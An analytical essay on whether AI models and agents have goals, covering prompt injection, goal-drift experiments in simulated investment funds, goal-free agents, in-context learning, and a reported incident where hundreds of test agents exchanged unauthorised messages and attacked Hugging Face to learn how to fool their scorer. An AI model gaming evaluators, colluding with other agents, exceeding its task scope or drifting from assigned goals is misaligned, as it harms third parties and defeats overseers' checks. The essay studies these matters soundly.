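In 2022 Butlin concluded that models trained only to predict the next word are not agents. As with AlexNet, such a model's outputs in training don't affect its later inputs, so it can't learn to produce one word in order to make something possible later. In use, software adds each output to the input, so this ability would help, but nothing in training favoured it. The forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* similarly argues that a predictor has no apparent incentive to take steps that are useful only beyond a single prediction.

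Millière and Buckner cite some evidence suggesting that language models anticipate words beyond the next one. Butlin had allowed that a model might consider what could follow a word in order to guess that word better, but this would not make it an agent, because it would not be choosing the word to influence its later inputs.

Feedback training is harder to classify, and the answer depends on what counts as one output. If a whole response is one output and doesn't affect which prompt comes next, training resembles a "bandit problem", in which a system learns which of several options yields the most reward. Butlin denies that systems that solve these problems are generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face. If each token is an output, however, early tokens change the input for later ones, and the score depends on the sequence. Training then looks more like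 Monte Carlo control, a method that values each action by the average total reward that followed it. Butlin considers that method sufficient for agency. The token-by-token description is closer to how the network operates, although the only environment the network affects in this way is its own text.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. For example, a model may have to repair a program by editing it, running the tests, reading the errors and editing again, and it gets a reward if the tests pass at the end. An early edit changes which errors appear later, and training strengthens edits that tend to lead to success. A model trained this way meets Butlin's conditions whichever way its outputs are counted, so his conclusion about pure predictors does not apply to it.

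According to Millière and Buckner's summary of *The Agency in Language Agents* (2025), Butlin himself takes a more favourable view of systems built around language models. He thinks many of them arguably count as agents, particularly if they have had feedback training or have added modules for memory and reflection. But he denies that most of them have desires, because their designers specify their goals and the systems have not learned a coherent set of their own. A prompted goal fits this description well, since the system has it only for the task at hand.

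On Butlin's view, an output is an action only if the right kind of learning explains it, so not everything an agent produces is an action. A model might learn to repair programs through reinforcement learning but write poems mostly because of dispositions it acquired in pretraining. "Repair this program" would then give it a goal in Butlin's sense, but "write a poem" might not, even though the model carries out both requests.

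### A colour that training never named

Suppose the designers train the instructed policy on eight colour words: red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, brown and pink. They then type "turquoise", on a grid that has both a turquoise square and a blue one. Let c(w) be the colour that a word w names. At least two rules fit everything in the training history:

- *Exact rule:* go to c(w).
- *Nearest-word rule:* go to c(v), where v is whichever of the eight trained words is closest to w in the network's internal coding.

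The exact rule and the nearest-word rule agree on all eight trained words, because the closest trained word to each is the word itself. They disagree on "turquoise" if its closest trained word is "blue". Reward cannot have favoured either rule, because turquoise has p(g) = 0 and drops out of the sum, so policies that follow different rules have exactly the same J. If the policy goes to the blue square, it fails on the exact rule and succeeds on the nearest-word rule, so watching it go there doesn't show whether it made a mistake.

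Millikan advises describing functions as generally as possible, which favours the exact rule, provided a single process handled all eight words. But a network could instead sort every input into one of eight bins and run a separate routine for each. The bins would then be part of the Normal explanation of its past successes.

The network's internal processing could therefore decide between the rules. As Millière and Buckner describe, researchers investigate such questions by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a feature from the activations. They then alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changes, since a network may carry information it never uses. Here, a probe could test whether the activations for "turquoise" carry a shade between blue and green or only the label "blue". Researchers could then shift the activations gradually from blue towards green. If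 the policy chose intermediate shades, this would support the exact rule, whereas a sudden jump would suggest bins. Millière and Buckner point out that such tests don't create a standard of success by themselves. On the etiological account, the tests help identify which process training selected, and that selection supplies the standard.

A network trained only on the grid probably couldn't make use of "turquoise", which would be an unfamiliar code. A policy built on a language model would have a better chance. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3 saw some colour words paired with numerical codes for amounts of red, green and blue, and then did well at supplying codes for colour words that weren't in the examples. Pretraining can evidently help a model relate an unfamiliar request to familiar ones. But Coelho Mollo and Millière add that this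 kind of correspondence is so easy to find that it can't give anything meaning unless the system also has the right history.

Broader training makes the nearest-word rule less likely, because eight bins are useless for millions of differently worded requests, but it doesn't remove the problem. In work that Millière and Buckner discuss, Lake and Baroni trained a network on many randomly generated tasks, each requiring it to infer the rules of a new miniature language from a few examples. The network matched human accuracy on new instructions, but critics found that it failed when instructions called for more repetitions than it had seen in training. "Repeat as often as the instruction requires" and "repeat as often as it requires, up to the longest case in training" both fit the network's training history, so the ambiguity about turquoise recurs for cases outside the range that training covered.

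Using the internal process to decide also has a drawback. If the network uses bins, a user who types "turquoise" and gets blue has no grounds for complaint on this theory, because the policy did what it is for. Most users would disagree, and they would probably appeal to what they or the designers intended, which is a rival source of standards.

### Whose instruction, and whose goal?

An instruction can also come from text that the model was only meant to read for information. Suppose a user tells a model to read a description of the grid and then go to the blue square. But someone has planted a sentence in the description telling the reader to go to the red square, and the model goes there instead. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

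Whether the planted sentence is an adaptor depends on the relation that training selected. If only users gave instructions during training, "carry out the instructions in the context" and "carry out the user's instructions" fit the training history equally well. Commercial chatbots complicate this further because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, some operators insert hidden instructions alongside the user's text. But if the developers included planted instructions in training and rewarded the model for ignoring them, only the user's words can be the adaptor, and a model that goes to red has made a mistake like a frog's when it snaps at a speck of dirt.

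If the faulty activations arose in something close to the Normal way, they inherit the function of doing what the user asked. The theory then implies that the hijacked model has the goal of reaching blue and is failing at it. This etiological goal helps identify the failure, but it doesn't help an operator predict the model's next move. The model may steer round obstacles to reach red, so the operator would do better to assume that it is heading there.

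A base model has had no instruction training, which raises a different difficulty. Given a story about a robot that always finds the blue square, it might write out the right moves. But its relational function is to continue text in the way the text would probably go on, and its adapted function is to do so for this story. If the story had made failure more likely, a failed run would have been the correct output. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas 2022) describes a similar test by Lin and colleagues, who asked language models questions that people often answer wrongly online. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. For a pure predictor, the false answers after the second prompt are not failures.

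In a narrow domain, training a network to predict can select for more than prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss Othello-GPT, a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. They suggest that it acquired the function of predicting legal moves because learning the rules was the most efficient way to reduce its errors. But nothing in that training rewarded winning, so a base model might acquire a function concerning the board in this way without acquiring a player's usual goal of winning.

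The robot does have a goal within the story. Andreas argues that a language model can infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever seems to have written a text, and that these inferences shape what it writes. He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced statements of that author's kind 89% of the time.

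Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate, because its apparent beliefs change from one article to the next. He thinks it can still act like a particular author when it is in the right state. On his view, beliefs belong to the individual agents that the model represents in context. The same could be true of goals. But the function of the state that represents an author is to make the text fit the author, which needn't include getting the author what he wants.

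An etiological theorist can separate the character's goal from the model's by asking whether the character could fail while the model succeeds. If a clumsy thief in a story is trying to reach the blue square, the most likely continuation may be that she trips and never gets there. A base model that writes this has succeeded, so the goal of reaching the square is hers and not the model's. Feedback training weakens this separation for the helpful assistant that most chatbots present, because people rate a response lower when the assistant fails to help. Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks weakens it further, because the model is rewarded only if the task succeeds, whatever character it adopts.

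The answer can therefore differ between two uses of the same model. If a user asks an instruction-trained model for a story about the thief, the model's purpose is to write the story, which may be better if she fails. If the user instead connects the model to a real robot on the grid and tells it to play a thief who reaches the blue square, the model must reach the square to carry out the request, so reaching it is the model's goal as well as the thief's.

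## What becomes of goals that a model sets itself during a long task?

Suppose a user tells a language model to steer a robot to the blue square, and a locked door stands in the way. The model writes "First fetch the key from the corner" and sends the robot to the corner. The user never mentioned a key, so the model set this goal itself. An etiological account can still explain it the same way it explained the user's instruction.

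Training rewarded the model for finishing tasks with many steps, which it did partly by writing intermediate steps that suited the request and the obstacles. Producing such steps is therefore one of its relational functions, and on this run the request and the locked door are the adaptors. The model produced the line about the key in roughly the Normal way, so the line inherits the functions the model performs through such lines: getting the key, opening the door with it, and reaching blue. Butlin's view gives the same result more directly, because reward learning credits an early step with the later success it makes possible.

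A subgoal can perform the most immediate of these functions but fail at the next. If the model fetches a key that doesn't fit the lock, it has achieved the subgoal, but the subgoal hasn't served its purpose of opening the lock. People's plans can fail in the same way, as when someone catches the train they planned to catch but it goes to the wrong town.

### Subgoals that outlast their use

Now suppose somebody unlocks the door while the robot is on its way to the corner, and the model fetches the key anyway. This is like a chameleon that walks from moss onto sand and stays green. Green was right when the chameleon's skin produced it, but the skin should have changed when the background did. Similarly, fetching the key was a good subgoal at the start, but the model should have dropped it once the door was unlocked.

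Safety researchers worry about a more lasting version of this failure. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use "intrinsification" to mean an AI system's adoption of an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective. They looked for early signs of it in a simulated investment fund managed by a language model. In each step, which represents a quarter of a year, the model receives news and share prices and then buys or sells. The profitable shares are not the low-emission ones, so the model can't serve both goals with the same money.

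In one set of runs, the experimenters prompted the model with the goal of minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It first had to maximise profit until the fund's assets passed a threshold, because a larger fund could do more for the environment. The experimenters fixed in advance when the fund would pass the threshold, which took as many as 64 steps in some runs. The model had to detect itself that the fund had passed the threshold and switch to cutting emissions.

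To measure drift, the researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had no profit phase. Let φ be the share of the available money that the model puts into shares that suit its assigned goal. The drift score is

D = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_run)

A model that puts 80% of its money into low-emission shares in the baseline and 60% in the test run scores 0.2. A second score measures inaction, which means keeping high-emission shares from the profit phase that the model should have sold.

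Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest of the four models, showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, and more by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. The intermediate goal came from the prompt, so the experiment shows how such goals can persist after they stop being useful, but it doesn't show how models invent them.

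Arike and colleagues also tested whether models drift because the prompt is tens of thousands of words back. Drift mostly fell when they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, which suggests that distance alone doesn't explain it. They then kept the other messages from the profit phase and replaced everything the model had written with random strings. The more of these strings the context contained, the worse the models did at returning to their task. The researchers call this only suggestive evidence that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier turns, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

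### Goals that replace the assigned one

In other runs, the model had no intermediate goal. For 30 quarters it received emails and news articles containing arguments against its assigned goal but no instructions to change course. When the prompt only stated the goal, models assigned to maximise profit drifted towards low emissions with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and models assigned to minimise emissions drifted towards profit with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a few sentences that described the assigned goal as the model's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

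In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with seven newer models or variants, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The models had instructions to maximise profit, and apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted during 30 quarters of pressure to cut emissions. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted again.

The newer models did worse when they took over partway through. Menon and colleagues gave them the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and had them continue for ten more quarters under the same prompt. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the same direction, mostly drifting further. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently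 returned to maximising profit.

This weakness depends heavily on the setting. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room. The prompt told the model to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure favoured treating the sickest first. Most of the newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, with Qwen3 the main exception. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

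### A failure or a new goal?

Qwen3's prompt gave it the goal of maximising profit, but it bought low-emission shares. On an etiological account, it failed at its assigned function, whereas on a behavioural account, which attributes goals based on what a system does or would do, it had acquired a new goal. Arike and colleagues describe their approach as behaviourist. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a system as a rational agent with goals where this gives useful predictions, and they make no claims about its internal states. But their scores measure distance from the goal in the prompt. Behaviour alone could show that a model's goal had changed, but not that the change was a mistake.

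Calling the drift a failure helps explain why Qwen3 drifted in one test and not the other. In training, a model's earlier output was presumably a fair guide to what it should do next, so relying on it normally helped the model succeed. But the earlier output was misleading when it came from GPT-4o mini. In Roloff's terms, Qwen3 was like a working coffee machine with no coffee in it, while GPT-4o mini, which drifted without another model's transcript, was more like a broken one. If so, Qwen3 should go back to maximising profit once someone removes the bad transcript. A clearer prompt might also help, but when Menon and colleagues tried one, it made a large difference only to GPT-5-mini.

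We can better predict what the model will buy next if we attribute a new goal to it. In one run, Qwen3 took over after GPT-4o mini had failed to switch from cutting emissions to making profit. Qwen3 compared the emissions of six companies and recommended investing in the lowest emitter. An operator who expected it to pick the most profitable share would have been wrong. Qwen3 also applied the same standard to the companies on offer that quarter rather than just repeating earlier purchases.

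Other cases of drift don't look like the pursuit of any goal. After taking over from GPT-4o mini in the longer goal-switching runs, most models put their new money into profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares they already held. Neither goal recommends that combination. In a similar run without a takeover, Qwen3 described two of its holdings as "prime candidates for sale" and then kept them because nobody had ordered it to sell. The drift score doesn't separate such cases from a real change of goal. With S for the money in shares that suit the assigned goal, M for the money in shares that don't, and T for the total budget, Menon and colleagues define the score as

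D = 0.5 − 0.5 (S − M)/T

A model that splits its money evenly scores 0.5, and so does one that invests nothing.

Experimenters could distinguish these possibilities on the grid. Suppose a model is told to go to blue but starts heading for red partway through, after reading a transcript full of trips to red. They could block its usual path to red. If it finds another path, reaching red is a goal in the behavioural sense, but if it keeps repeating the old moves against the barrier, it is only copying. They could then remind it of the instruction. A model that had been misled should turn back towards blue, whereas one that had come to value reaching red might carry on.

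The etiological and behavioural verdicts can both be useful, since the first is about the standard that applies to Qwen3 and the second is about what it will do next. They conflict only if both are meant to identify the model's one real goal. When a model drifts and keeps adjusting its actions to reach a new target, "goal" is the better word for that new target, as the behavioural description has it. The etiological account then explains why reaching it still counts as going wrong.

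However, the etiological verdict is insecure because a language model has more than one history. Pretraining favoured continuing whatever pattern the text had established, and by that standard a model that continues GPT-4o mini's drift has succeeded. An etiological theorist can reply that later training made continuing the text serve the user's instructions, much as recent rather than ancient selection determines what a penguin's flippers are for. But later training commonly also favours helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and Arike and colleagues found that messages caused more drift when they appealed to these traits. A model that gives up profit after an email about polluted groundwater may therefore be failing at its assigned function while performing another that training gave it.

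Menon and colleagues also ran a test in which the assignment is unclear. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they changed its original prompt to name emissions instead, without telling it. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The version that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal, and in one run it said it had been doing "the complete opposite" of its mandate. If training favoured following the current prompt, the standard version failed. But if prompts never changed partway through training tasks, "follow the prompt" and "stick to the goal you have been pursuing" fit the training history equally well.

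### Goals chosen when there is no task

A drifting model departs from an assigned task, but in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tried to give models no task at all. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. In the prompt, he told them, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each cycle ended with a note that the model received at the start of the next. The models could also store entries in a lasting memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations.

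Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. All six runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 were philosophical, but Grok 4 showed a different pattern in each of its three runs. Three runs per model are too few to establish a stable preference.

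In one of the o3 runs, the model decided to build a knowledge base and began with ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with pheromones, and some search algorithms imitate this. The model proposed adding "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes, wrote out an algorithm, analysed a small example mathematically, and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run code, so it reasoned through the program and found four bugs. The behavioural case for a goal is strong here, because the model corrected its own work to bring it closer to a target it had set several cycles earlier.

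The etiological account can explain the smaller steps in the same way as it explains the key. Writing the program served the plan to test the algorithm, and finding the bugs served the program. The account explains much less well why the model was working on ants at all. Szeider described the model in the prompt as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so working on ants has the derived function of complying with the prompt. But philosophising about memory would have complied just as well, so this function gives no standard by which the ant project in particular could fail.

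Training might give such goals a purpose beyond compliance. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and architecture. If OpenAI's training rewarded models for producing finished pieces of work, the tendency to start projects could be a selected effect. But o3's choice of ants might only be a by-product, like the ease of recognising a zebra in a photograph. The etiological account may therefore explain why o3 set itself a project, but on that account the project it chose may have no purpose beyond compliance.

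A model can also set its own standard of success and fall short. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. Instead it first reread the description of itself in its memory, then recorded that the prediction had failed. The prediction gives the behavioural account a standard of a kind, since the model checked its conduct against it. But the model's larger aim was to learn whether it could predict itself, and the failed prediction was a useful result for that aim.

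### What the agents were after at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

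Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers, although the investigators understood that OpenAI's version made no such check. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, started from the same assumption. But Cotra (2026) explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents already had a general way of working out the answers, so they could have stopped there if they had wanted only the answers. In a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) lists some less common reasons for joining, such as finding solutions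 to particular tasks.

The stated task partly explains this aim. The instructions permitted only one way of solving each problem and warned that other approaches would fail, and the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. But the test accidentally included problems that the permitted method couldn't solve, roughly 30–40% of the total by its designers' estimate. Agents given these problems looked for other ways to pass, and fooling the scorer would let them pass without doing what the instructions asked.

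Training could explain why an agent would pass a check without doing what was asked. Whenever a model earns reward by fooling the check, training favours passing the check over doing the task, just as it can favour pleasing raters over telling the truth. If that happened often in these agents' training, an etiological account would imply that they were performing a function training had given them, even if OpenAI wanted something else. Calling their behaviour a failure would then require another standard, such as the instructions or OpenAI's intentions.

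Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether this happened. METR wants investigators to ask what motives drove an incident and how those motives arose from training and deployment, but the agents' training was outside the scope of this investigation. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages in training since May. This shows that the habit began before the test, but it doesn't show that training rewarded it.

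Some agents also put their own results at risk to get information for the others, which is hard to explain by reward for an agent's own success. The usual methods of reinforcement learning strengthen the actions in a run according to that run's own reward, so training would tend to discourage an agent from giving up its score to help another, unless the designers had rewarded agents for the group's results. This applies even though the agents were nearly all copies of one model. In evolution, a gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives carry copies of it, but when each run is rewarded only for its own result, a copy's success does not reinforce the actions of the agent that helped it.

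One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could supply the missing history. Wijk and colleagues add that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. In that case the goal came from text that appeared where a user's instruction normally would, rather than from the original task or the agent's own planning. The volunteers may also have given up less than it seems, because some had little budget left or believed they could no longer pass.

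The investigators had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those AI agents often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so their accounts of its motives may be too charitable. There is still fairly good behavioural evidence that the agents in the transcripts wanted to fool the scorer, because they kept working on that after they had the answers, but it is unclear where that aim came from.

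### Goals kept in memory files

Cotra observes that some of the agents' projects lasted through several agents' runs. A goal can outlast the process that set it if someone writes it down where later agents will read it. Many ordinary agents do this for themselves by keeping notes in files that they read when they resume work. Szeider's models had an average of about 6 to 32 stored entries at the end of their runs, depending on the model, and they could change or delete any of them.

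When an agent reads "continue the ant project" in its notes, the note can act as an adaptor, much as a user's word does, if training rewarded the agent for acting on its own notes. The note also has a derived function from the session in which the agent wrote it. If the file lasts for hundreds of sessions, the note may also acquire its own history of selection. Suppose an agent that solves a new grid every day keeps a dozen notes and regularly deletes the ones that haven't helped. "Look for a key before trying the door" survives because it has often helped the agent reach blue sooner. If Garson is right that differential retention within a population can create functions, this note has a function of its own, and would have it even if the agent had first written it by accident.

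Many notes would not qualify, since they remain only because no one deleted them. Szeider recorded how many entries remained, but not whether they remained because they were useful, and ten cycles leave little time for selection.

Over a longer period, the same process could turn a failure into a function. Suppose the agent wrongly records its main goal as "collect keys" when the user had asked it to reach blue. At first the note is a faulty product of the mechanism that records goals. On the behavioural account, an agent that reliably follows the note already has the goal of collecting keys, while on the etiological account it is still failing to reach blue. But suppose the user likes having the keys, and keeps this file while discarding others that produce fewer. After enough rounds, the note persists because it leads to keys. The agent then has the goal of collecting keys on both accounts,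 though the change from failure to function may have been gradual.

Notes can also survive for reasons unrelated to the work. If an agent writes "never delete this note" and obeys it every morning, the note persists because of its effect on the agent. On Garson's theory, the note could acquire the function of preventing its own deletion if this effect is why it outlasts other notes. The agent would behave as if protecting the note were one of its goals, even though neither the user nor training had favoured protecting it.

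## Can learning within the context window create a goal?

A note in a memory file can acquire a function by outlasting other notes because of its effects. The in-context learner's record of rewarded trips to blue seems similar, but the unsuccessful episodes remain in the context too. Since the weights are also fixed, any selection would have to take place in the activations.

### How a model can learn with fixed weights

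*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) points out that a model with fixed weights can adapt only through its forward pass, the computation that turns the context into an output. Most language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to pass information between tokens. Researchers have proposed several ways a transformer's forward pass could amount to learning.

One early proposal was that the forward pass imitates gradient descent, the method that trains the weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues considered contexts that contain N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new x for which the model must supply y. A linear model predicts Wx, and one step of gradient descent on its squared error changes W by

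ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

Suppose W starts at 0, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and η is 0.4. Then ΔW = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6. One can also get this answer without ever storing W, by computing

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

which here is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. This is a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by the product of its own input and the new one. A simplified attention layer can compute such a sum in one pass. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that do it, and found that small networks trained on problems of this kind ended up with matching weights.

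If a forward pass carries out gradient descent, the argument that training is a form of selection might also apply within that pass. But the argument requires later steps that leave a useful pattern in place, so it could apply only to a network with many layers that each carry out a step.

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Later work still treats the idea as a possibility. *Learning without training* (2025) derives the same equivalence for a simplified model and calls it an existence proof that the model can learn this way. Transformers can also carry out other standard statistical methods in context, including ridge regression and Lasso, according to the survey of earlier results in *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025).

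Alternatively, examples may call up a task the network can already perform. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. Their prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers the network added a particular vector (a list of numbers) to its activations, and then answered "Warsaw" rather than "Poland". When they added the same vector while the network processed "China", the output moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Researchers often call such compact task representations function vectors, after work by Todd and colleagues. If the in-context learner works this way, the record may only have switched on a routine that training had already produced.

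Neither proposal deals directly with rewards, but attention can also imitate the method by which DQN learned to play Atari games. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a result by Wang and colleagues, who found weights with which each layer performs one step of temporal-difference learning on the record in the context. Let φᵢ describe the i-th situation in the record, and let w be the numbers that turn such a description into an estimate of future reward. From one layer to the next,

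w′ = w + Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ + γw·φᵢ₊₁ − w·φᵢ)φᵢ

The expression in brackets is DQN's error, except that it estimates the value of a fixed policy instead of the best available action. In the corridor of squares A, B and C, a policy that learned by changing its weights needed three runs before credit for reaching blue got back to A. Here one run in the context is enough, because the first layer gives C a value of 1, the second gives B 0.9, and the third gives A 0.81.

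These results concern estimating how good a policy is, rather than choosing a better one. They also show what a transformer can do, whereas Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined what one had learned when trained on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. The transformer's strategies fitted neither standard model-free learning, which learns the value of actions directly, nor standard model-based planning, which searches a learned model of the environment. It stored intermediate computations with the tokens for past experiences and retrieved them when it had to decide.

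### Training a model to learn from rewards

Engineers can also train a network specifically to learn from rewards in its context. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its final successes. They then trained a transformer to predict each action aₜ from the preceding history h and the current observation oₜ by minimising

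−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The source algorithm keeps improving through each history, so the transformer can predict the algorithm's actions accurately only by inferring how the policy should improve next.

Dark Room, one of Laskin and colleagues' test environments, resembles the coloured grid. The agent starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine room with an invisible goal square, observes only its own coordinates, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal. Laskin and colleagues report that the trained network improves by trial and error in several environments with its weights fixed, and needs less experience to do so than the source algorithm did.

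Butlin denies that a network trained to copy a successful player's moves is an agent. That argument doesn't apply directly to algorithm distillation, where the network copies a learning algorithm and its moves in a new room depend on the results of its own earlier moves. But Butlin also requires that the learning process have the function of promoting reward, and this network's training favoured only accurate prediction of another algorithm's actions. If the source algorithm had learned to avoid rewards, the same training would have favoured a network that learned to avoid them too. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes such a network as inferring which task it faces and then acting as the source algorithm would on that task. On an etiological account, doing this is probably the network's function, and it pursues reward only because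 the source algorithm did.

A method called ORBIT avoids this difficulty by rewarding the learner itself. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3 language models on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played each game three times in a row with its earlier attempts still in context, and its reward was the number of successes across all three attempts.

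For each game, the method compares several sequences and strengthens the moves in those that did better than average. Suppose four sequences contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes. Their average is 1, so training strengthens every move in the last sequence, including those in its failed first attempt. If that attempt failed because the model was exploring, and what it found led to the later successes, training favours the exploration.

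The researchers then tested the model on 256 mazes and 256 games of Mastermind, neither of which was in its training. The figures are success rates on the third attempt for the model with eight billion weights.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22% | 27% |
| Reward for single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

After failing the first maze attempt, the original model visited an average of 1.64 new places on the second, the version trained on single attempts visited 4.11, and the ORBIT model visited 4.69. Most of the extra exploration therefore didn't require training across attempts. The success rates are better evidence that ORBIT taught the model to use its earlier experience.

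ORBIT gives a model the relational function of using what it learns in early attempts to succeed in later ones. If a model with this function discovers that blue squares earn reward, it has a derived purpose of reaching blue, for much the same reason that a model instructed to reach blue does. The maze experiment doesn't test this directly, because the prompt told the model to reach the goal, so the model had to learn a route rather than what to aim for.

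### Do the rewards make a difference?

Even without special training, language models often improve when their context contains earlier attempts and scores. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores caused this improvement. They gave models programming problems and used the share of tests a program passed as its reward score. In some runs they flipped the scores, so that a program that passed 80% of the tests appeared with a score of 20%. In others they used random scores or none.

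Qwen-3.5-9B improved over 50 attempts at each problem, whichever scores the researchers gave it. It did slightly worse with flipped scores than with true ones, but still much better than when it was shown no past attempts. The researchers found a similar pattern over ten attempts in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments.

They also gave six models a fixed set of five past attempts per problem and varied only the scores. In 213 of 360 combinations of model and problem, the attempts brought no improvement. The attempts helped in the other 147, but true scores beat both flipped and random scores in only 14 of these. This method counts ties as insensitivity to reward, so it may miss some influence on problems where every version did equally well. The direct measurements of copying are more persuasive.

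For those measurements, Kwon and colleagues showed Qwen-3.5-9B ten of its earlier programs and counted how often it wrote one of them again. It did so 16.3% of the time when it hadn't seen the programs, 34.3% when it saw them without scores, and 30.5% when it saw them with their true scores. Labelling all ten as failures lowered the rate only to about 27%. Moving the best program to the end of the list raised how often the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%, a much larger change than any from altering its score.

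The scores did shift the model's behaviour in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. But the largest effect of a score on the probability of repeating a program was about 14% of the largest effect of showing the program at all. Scrambling the order of lines in the past programs, so that they no longer made sense, did not reduce performance, but replacing them with programs for a different problem halved it.

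These results may understate how much models use rewards in a case like the coloured grid. A programming problem says what the program must do, so a model can aim at a correct program without looking at any scores, whereas the in-context learner has only the rewards to guide it. *The Value Axis* (2026) uses a game closer to the learner's situation, in which a model repeatedly edits paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a metaphor, and receives only +1 or −1 in reply. The researchers compared activations before and after the model in the conversation discovers the criterion, and found a direction that they interpret as encoding whether the model is on the right track. However, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 300 conversations, including the discoveries, so they don't show how well a model finds such a criterion for itself. Kwon and colleagues also left out models with more than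 100 billion weights and models trained to learn from rewards in context.

### What could have been selected?

Suppose the in-context learner has a record of four episodes. It went to red and got 0, then to green and got 0, and then twice to blue and got 1 each time. Three simple rules would all make it more likely to choose blue in the fifth episode:

- *Reinforcement:* choose each colour in proportion to 1 plus the total reward it has earned.
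- *Copying:* choose each colour in proportion to 1 plus the number of times it appears in the record.
- *Inference:* assume that each colour either always pays or never does, and choose at random among those most likely to pay.

| Rule | Chance of blue with no record | With the true record | With the rewards flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| Copying | 33% | 43% | 43% |
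| Inference | 33% | 100% | 0% |

If the model is copying past behavior, none of that behavior has been selected because it earned reward. Past visits to blue lead to more visits to blue, but they would have done so at any score. Flipping the rewards shows whether a model is copying, and by that test Kwon and colleagues' models mostly were.

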